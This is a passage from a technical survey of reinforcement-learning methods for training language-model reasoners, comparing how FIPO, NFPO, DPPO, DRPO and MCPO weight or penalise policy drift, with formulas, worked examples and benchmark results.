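The same weight can be explained as credit assignment, in which case it should help because drift identifies tokens that lead to good or bad reasoning. It can also be explained as a correction for stored responses that no longer represent what the policy would write.

The two explanations can account differently for the same number. In one failed response, the model wrote "However, this does not fit" and reconsidered its answer. The forward trace reduced the penalty on these words to 0.8 of its usual size. Yoon and colleagues say this spares a sound attempt at self-correction. The simpler explanation, from importance sampling, is that the current policy has become less likely to write this failing text.

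Reducing the number of updates per batch would not show whether the weight corrects for stale data or assigns credit, because both explanations predict that its benefit should shrink. When training is fully on-policy, each batch is used for just one update, so there is no stale data to correct. Every ratio to π_old is then 1, so FIPO's credit signal disappears too.

The evidence is mixed. CTPO's results support the stale-data explanation, because CTPO uses the ratios of earlier tokens, which carry no information about what the current token leads to. On four mathematics competitions, with a Python interpreter available, CTPO averaged 51.4% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 43.2% for GRPO. With Qwen3-14B, CTPO averaged 58.8% and GRPO 54.6%. But CTPO also widens its clipping range for later tokens, and without that change its average with the 14B model fell to 55.7%.

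*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* found that GRPO hardly needed the current token's ratio as a multiplier with two updates per batch. Correcting for stale data may therefore matter little when the data are only slightly stale. Importance weights must also fall below 1 for text that has become less likely, but FIPO's 32B run did not allow weights below 1.

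NFPO's ratios normally use the probabilities recorded by the software that generated the responses. One ablation recomputes them with the training software, which removes the small mismatch between the two programs. This should help if the ratios work by assigning credit, because the mismatch is then noise. But if they work by correcting for stale data, the recorded probabilities are the right ones, because they produced the data. Recomputing lowered the average from 30.7% to 29.3%, which favours correction, but it may also have changed the limit on drift, which uses the same probabilities.

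Better tests would measure the correction directly. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (Siboni, 2026) did this for the ratios of earlier tokens, using a problem small enough to calculate the exact gradient. It compared gradients by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. After large drift, PPO's gradient had a cosine of 0.20 with the exact one. Multiplying by the earlier ratios raised to the power 0.25 increased the cosine to 0.53, and a power of 0.5 increased it to 0.81.

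Siboni also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to fill in short records. In one version of the task, the correct last entry depended on the first, so leaving out the earlier ratios biased the updates. With a power of 0.1, the correction raised the average reward early in training by 6.7 percentage points over PPO and helped in all 16 pairs of runs. In a version without that dependence, and so without that bias, the gain was 1.9 points and only 8 of 16 pairs improved. In separate scheduling tasks with common training settings, drift was tiny and the correction beat PPO in only 4 of 60 comparisons.

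The same approach would work for the future ratios in NFPO and FIPO. After several updates on one batch, researchers could sample many new responses to the same prompts from the current policy and compute a fresh gradient. If the weights correct for stale data, they should bring the gradient from the old responses closer to the fresh one. If they improve training without doing so, the gain must come from something else, such as credit assignment or smoothing.

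A second test would separate the drift signal from the staleness of the data. The trainer would generate new responses before every update, but compute the weights from log-ratios to a snapshot several updates old. The data would then need no correction, while the weights would still reflect recent drift. If the weights still helped, and shuffling them among tokens removed the benefit, the result would support credit assignment. If the weights stopped helping with fresh data, correction would be the better explanation.

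## DRPO and MCPO: penalties that depend on the advantage or on mastery

NFPO clearly outscored GRPO only when it used DPPO's rule for limiting drift, so the form of the limit can matter as much as a weight on the advantage. The strength of a fixed KL penalty is hard to choose. In *ARMOR* (2026), coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the collapse of a DAPO run, and a coefficient of 1 kept training stable but stopped the model from improving. Two methods from 2026 still penalize drift but let the rewards determine how strongly. DRPO scales its penalty by the size of the advantage, and MCPO penalizes drift only on prompts that the model already solves.

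### DPPO's hard limit

DRPO builds on DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization), which changes the test that clipping uses. For tokens drawn from π_old, |ρ − 1| averages to twice the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that has moved between tokens. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore describes clipping as a limit on a noisy, single-sample estimate of that distance.

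*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced DPPO, gives two examples where the ratio is misleading. A rare token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range, although only about 1% of the probability mass has moved. A common token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, just inside the range, although 19% of the probability mass has moved.

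The simplest version of DPPO measures the shift in the sampled token's probability, |π_θ − π_old|. If the shift exceeds a threshold δ, commonly 0.15, and the update would move the probability farther in the same direction, the trainer drops the token's gradient. Another version also tracks the 20 most likely tokens, but it performed about the same.

The researchers tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should reach 100% accuracy on them. Training without any limit on drift eventually collapsed, even at a very low learning rate, while DPPO came close to 100%. The researchers then tried a much looser rule, which blocked updates only on tokens in failed responses whose probability had fallen by 0.5 or more. This prevented the collapse, although it blocked at most 0.5%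 of updates. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent it. The damage in this test therefore came from lowering the probability of tokens that had been likely. Most of the drift was harmless, but a uniform penalty would have penalized it along with the harmful updates.

DPPO also trained more stably than GRPO in larger runs on Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. With a learned reward model, it raised the reward faster and further than GRPO on two other models. One of these models also won about 80% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark of open-ended answers, which suggests that the higher reward was not just over-optimisation.

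DPPO still uses the token's ratio to decide whether an update would increase drift. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can be wrong. Suppose π_old gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and π_θ gives them 0.80, 0.08 and 0.12. Making the third token more likely moves its own ratio farther from 1. But it takes probability mainly from the first token, which is well above its probability under π_old, so the KL divergence from π_old falls.

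The method predicts the change in the whole divergence and drops a token only if the divergence would rise. In tests on 61 batches, this rule and the old one disagreed on about 82 of the 1,435 tokens beyond the limit in each batch. The divergence rose after 34.2% of the disputed updates that the new rule kept and 36.9% of those that the old rule kept. The new rule's measured effect on drift is small, but it also gave higher accuracy in all four training settings.

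### DRPO's penalty and the point of reversal

Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO), from June 2026, replaces DPPO's sudden cut-off with a smooth penalty. Each token contributes

$$J_t=\rho_t\hat A-\frac{|\hat A|}{2\delta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\,(\rho_t-1)^2,$$

where π_old here means the token's probability under the rollout policy. Differentiating gives the usual gradient, ρÂ∇log π_θ, multiplied by

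$$w_t=1-\operatorname{sign}\!\big[\hat A(\rho_t-1)\big]\,\frac{|\pi_\theta-\pi_{\mathrm{old}}|}{\delta}.$$

If a token's probability has moved in the direction its advantage favours, the token's weight falls below 1. The weight reaches zero when the shift equals δ and is negative beyond that, so the update moves the probability back. If the probability has moved the other way, the weight rises above 1 and the update reverses the shift faster.

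The table gives the weights for the three-token response from the first section, with δ = 0.15. DPPO would give all three tokens a weight of 1, because no shift exceeds the threshold.

| Token | Shift from π_old | DRPO weight, correct response | DRPO weight, wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | +0.06 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| 3 | −0.08 | 1.53 | 0.47 |

If token 2's probability rose further, from 0.36 to 0.50, its shift would be 0.20. In a correct response, DPPO would then drop the token's gradient, while DRPO would give it a weight of −0.33, pushing the probability back down.

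The update reverses at a probability ratio of

$$\rho^*=1+\operatorname{sign}(\hat A)\,\frac{\delta}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}.$$

For token 2, which started at 0.30, the update reverses at a ratio of 1.5 in a correct response and 0.5 in a wrong one. For a token that started at 0.80, it reverses at 1.19 or 0.81. A token that started at 0.01 can become 16 times as likely before its update reverses. Its probability can also fall to zero without a reversal, because it starts too low to drop by 0.15. Its weight stays above 0.93 throughout the fall. DRPO therefore gives little protection to a rare solution that training is eliminating.

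An earlier method, SPO, uses the same penalty without the factor π_old, so its weight depends on |ρ − 1| instead of the probability shift. For the token whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 in a correct response, the weight would be −494 under SPO (with a threshold of 0.2) and 0.93 under DRPO (with δ = 0.15). This difference matters because tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of those sampled from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

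### Why the advantage scales the penalty

Without the factor |Â|, the reward and the penalty would balance when

$$\pi_\theta-\pi_{\mathrm{old}}=\delta\hat A,$$

so the boundary would move with the advantage. With the factor, |Â| multiplies both sides of the balance and cancels. The table shows the shift at which the update reverses for groups of eight responses, again with δ = 0.15.

| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Unscaled boundary if correct | Unscaled boundary if wrong | DRPO boundary |
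|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

An unscaled penalty lets a rare success move the policy much farther than a common failure. That could be useful if advantages were exact, but GRPO estimates them from a few responses, so one lucky answer can produce a large advantage. DRPO's fixed boundary keeps the estimated advantage from determining how far a token may move.

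The scaling also means that the drift of a token at DRPO's boundary indicates only the sign of its advantage, because all tokens there have moved by the same amount, δ. With an unscaled penalty, a token at its balance point has moved in proportion to its advantage, much as the log-ratio is a scaled advantage after an exact mirror-descent step.

DRPO subtracts a penalty from its objective, which has the effect of multiplying the advantage in the gradient by a weight based on drift. A method can therefore both penalize drift and weight advantages by it. FIPO also multiplies the advantage by a weight, but in successful responses it gives more weight to text that has become more likely, whereas DRPO gives less. Unlike FIPO's weight, DRPO's can become negative and reverse the update.

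### What the DRPO experiments show

DRPO was tested in six settings: a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at three levels of numerical precision, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model from DPPO's stability test. Lower precision makes training harder because it widens the gap between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them.

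On AIME 2024 and 2025, DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods in every setting. GRPO and SPO were often unstable, especially at low precision. Training with no limit on drift sometimes did well, but accuracy dropped in three of the six settings. In one of these, with the 4-billion-parameter model, it fell from 25% to 17%.

DPPO trained stably on the 30-billion-parameter model at ordinary precision, but it learned more slowly than DRPO and finished lower. In one case, where both training and generation used low precision, DPPO with its threshold tuned to 0.6 did about as well as DRPO. DRPO's lead may therefore come partly from needing less tuning.

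The developers also compared KL and total-variation penalties, each with and without the factor |Â|. Both penalties clearly did better with the factor, but neither matched DRPO. Removing the factor from DRPO itself lowered accuracy and made training less stable. An unscaled KL penalty also did worse than DRPO in all six settings.

Their explanation is that a penalty's gradient matters more than the name of its divergence:

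- The total-variation penalty corrects a shift of 0.001 as strongly as one of 0.3, because its gradient weight depends only on whether the token has moved with or against its advantage.
- The KL penalty, measured as KL(π_old‖π_θ), never reverses an update with a positive advantage. With a negative advantage, it reverses the update at a fixed ratio, so rare and common tokens can move by very different amounts.

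However, the KL comparison does not isolate the effect of a fixed boundary, because scaling this penalty also changes how strongly the model learns from prompts of different difficulty. In its simplest form, the penalty adds an upward push to every sampled token. Scaling makes that push proportional to |Â|, even before the policy has drifted. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct response then gets three times as much extra push as each wrong one, and if six are correct, the ratio is reversed.

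The experiments set the threshold to 12.5, but it is also unclear which quantity this refers to. If it is the δ in the formula, no update could reverse, because a probability cannot move by more than 1. The weights would stay between 0.92 and 1.08, and DRPO would keep every update that DPPO drops, at almost full strength. If 12.5 is instead the coefficient 1/(2δ), δ is 0.04 and reversals are possible.

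In a further test, the developers applied the penalty only beyond DPPO's boundary. This worked about as well as applying it everywhere, and they concluded that most of the gain comes from pulling tokens back. If δ is 12.5, however, the gain over DPPO would have to come from keeping those tokens' gradients instead.

### MCPO: protecting prompts the model already solves

DRPO's penalty disappears when the advantage is zero, as it is when all the responses to a prompt are correct. Updates on other prompts can then change the model's answers to that prompt without penalty. In *MCPO* (Mastery-Consolidated Policy Optimization), Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) penalize drift on exactly these prompts, which they call mastered. The rewards indicate that the model's current behaviour works there, so further change can improve it little and could make it worse.

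They first measured the problem by training Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO, using 16 responses per prompt and not filtering out mastered prompts. Mastered prompts eventually made up about a quarter of each batch. When the researchers retested these prompts after the next training step, average accuracy was about 95%.

This fall is weaker evidence of forgetting than it appears. A model that solves a prompt 95% of the time has a 44% chance of getting 16 answers out of 16 right, and would then seem to get worse on a second test even if the model itself had not changed. Testing the same model twice would show how much of the fall comes from chance.

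MCPO's penalty uses each token's log-ratio d to the policy before the last gradient step, an anchor at least as recent as the rollout policy. With a drift budget b, the penalty is

$$\phi(d)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } |d|\le b,\\ k_3(d)-k_3(\pm b) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad k_3(d)=e^{d}-d-1,$$

where the sign of b matches the sign of d. The researchers set b to 0.01 and the penalty's coefficient to 1. A token can therefore become about 1% more or less likely without any penalty.

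Beyond the budget, the push back towards the anchor equals ρ − 1, where ρ is measured against that anchor. If a token's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.36, the push is 0.2, a fifth of the push from an advantage of 1. The penalty can correct drift but not prevent it, because it acts only after an update has moved the policy.

The budget also applies to each step separately. A token whose log-probability moved by 0.01 in the same direction for 1,000 steps would not be penalised, but its total log-ratio would be 10. MCPO therefore limits how fast mastered behaviour changes, but not how much it can change over a run. If the changes begin to cause wrong answers, the prompt is no longer mastered and the ordinary advantages become nonzero again.

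MCPO also gives more weight than GRPO does to prompts that the model solves more than half the time but not always. In GRPO, a prompt's influence is proportional to √(p(1−p)), where p is the model's success rate on that prompt. This factor is 0.5 when half of the responses are correct and 0.24 when 15 of 16 are. MCPO keeps it at 0.5 for all prompts with 0.5 < p < 1.

The table separates the two changes for Qwen3-8B-Base. It gives average accuracy over eight attempts and pass@8, both in percent.

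| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, pass@8 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2025, pass@8 | AMC 2023 | AMC 2023, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.0 | 64.8 | 30.8 | 48.2 | 84.4 | 97.1 |
| New prompt weights only | 40.4 | 65.6 | 31.7 | 48.8 | 84.1 | 97.2 |
| Drift penalty only | 44.2 | 68.1 | 33.8 | 50.7 | 86.3 | 97.5 |
| Both (MCPO) | 44.6 | 70.1 | 33.3 | 50.7 | 86.6 | 98.4 |

Most of MCPO's improvement comes from the drift penalty. Compared with a run that used only the new prompt weights, adding the penalty raised scores by 4.2 points on AIME 2024, 1.7 on AIME 2025 and 2.5 on AMC 2023. This comparison is fairer than one with DAPO, which filters out mastered prompts. The penalty also raised pass@8 on all three benchmarks, so limiting drift on solved problems did not make the model less able to solve other problems.

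On Qwen3-14B-Base, MCPO's average accuracy was 1.6 to 2.9 points higher than DAPO's. As with NFPO, the gains on both models could be due to chance, because AIME scores can vary widely between runs.

Accuracy on mastered prompts was also higher and steadier from one step to the next under MCPO than under DAPO. This is consistent with less forgetting, but a generally more accurate model would also lose less accuracy when retested. Applying the same penalty to randomly chosen prompts would test whether mastery is a good basis for deciding where to penalize drift more.

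### Drift limits when rewards are rare

A reward also gives no direction when every response fails. *Target Policy Optimization* tested a KL penalty in this situation with a very small transformer that had two layers and four attention heads. The model started from random weights and learned to reverse sequences of 7 to 10 tokens from a two-token vocabulary. It received a reward only if the whole answer was correct. GRPO sampled eight answers per prompt and made several passes over each batch. Its penalty measured drift from the rollout policy, with β = 0.04.

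The table gives the percentage of wrong answers after training, averaged over 20 runs.

| Sequence length | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5 | 66.6 |
| 8 | 27.6 | 92.5 |
| 9 | 30.0 | Above 95 |
| 10 | 50.4 | Above 95 |

The benefit probably depended on reusing each batch. In another experiment, with sequences of length 8 and 32 answers per prompt, GRPO had an error rate of only 4.3% with one pass over each batch. A penalty measured from the rollout policy has no gradient at the start of that pass, so it could have done little. However, the error rate did not rise steadily with more passes. It was 37.6% with two, 6.3% with four and 1.1% with sixteen.

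A further test removed the entire loss, including the KL penalty, for groups in which every answer had the same reward. With four passes, this raised the error rate from 6.3% to 29.7%. The advantages in these groups are zero, so the groups only pulled the policy back towards π_old after other groups had moved it. Early in training, about 90% of groups contained no correct answer, so much of this pull came from prompts that the model could not yet solve.

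MCPO would apply no penalty to those prompts. They provide no evidence that the current behaviour is worth keeping, but also no reason to accept changes caused by other prompts. The KL penalty was tested only on the small transformer, and a language model that already solves many problems may not need the same protection.
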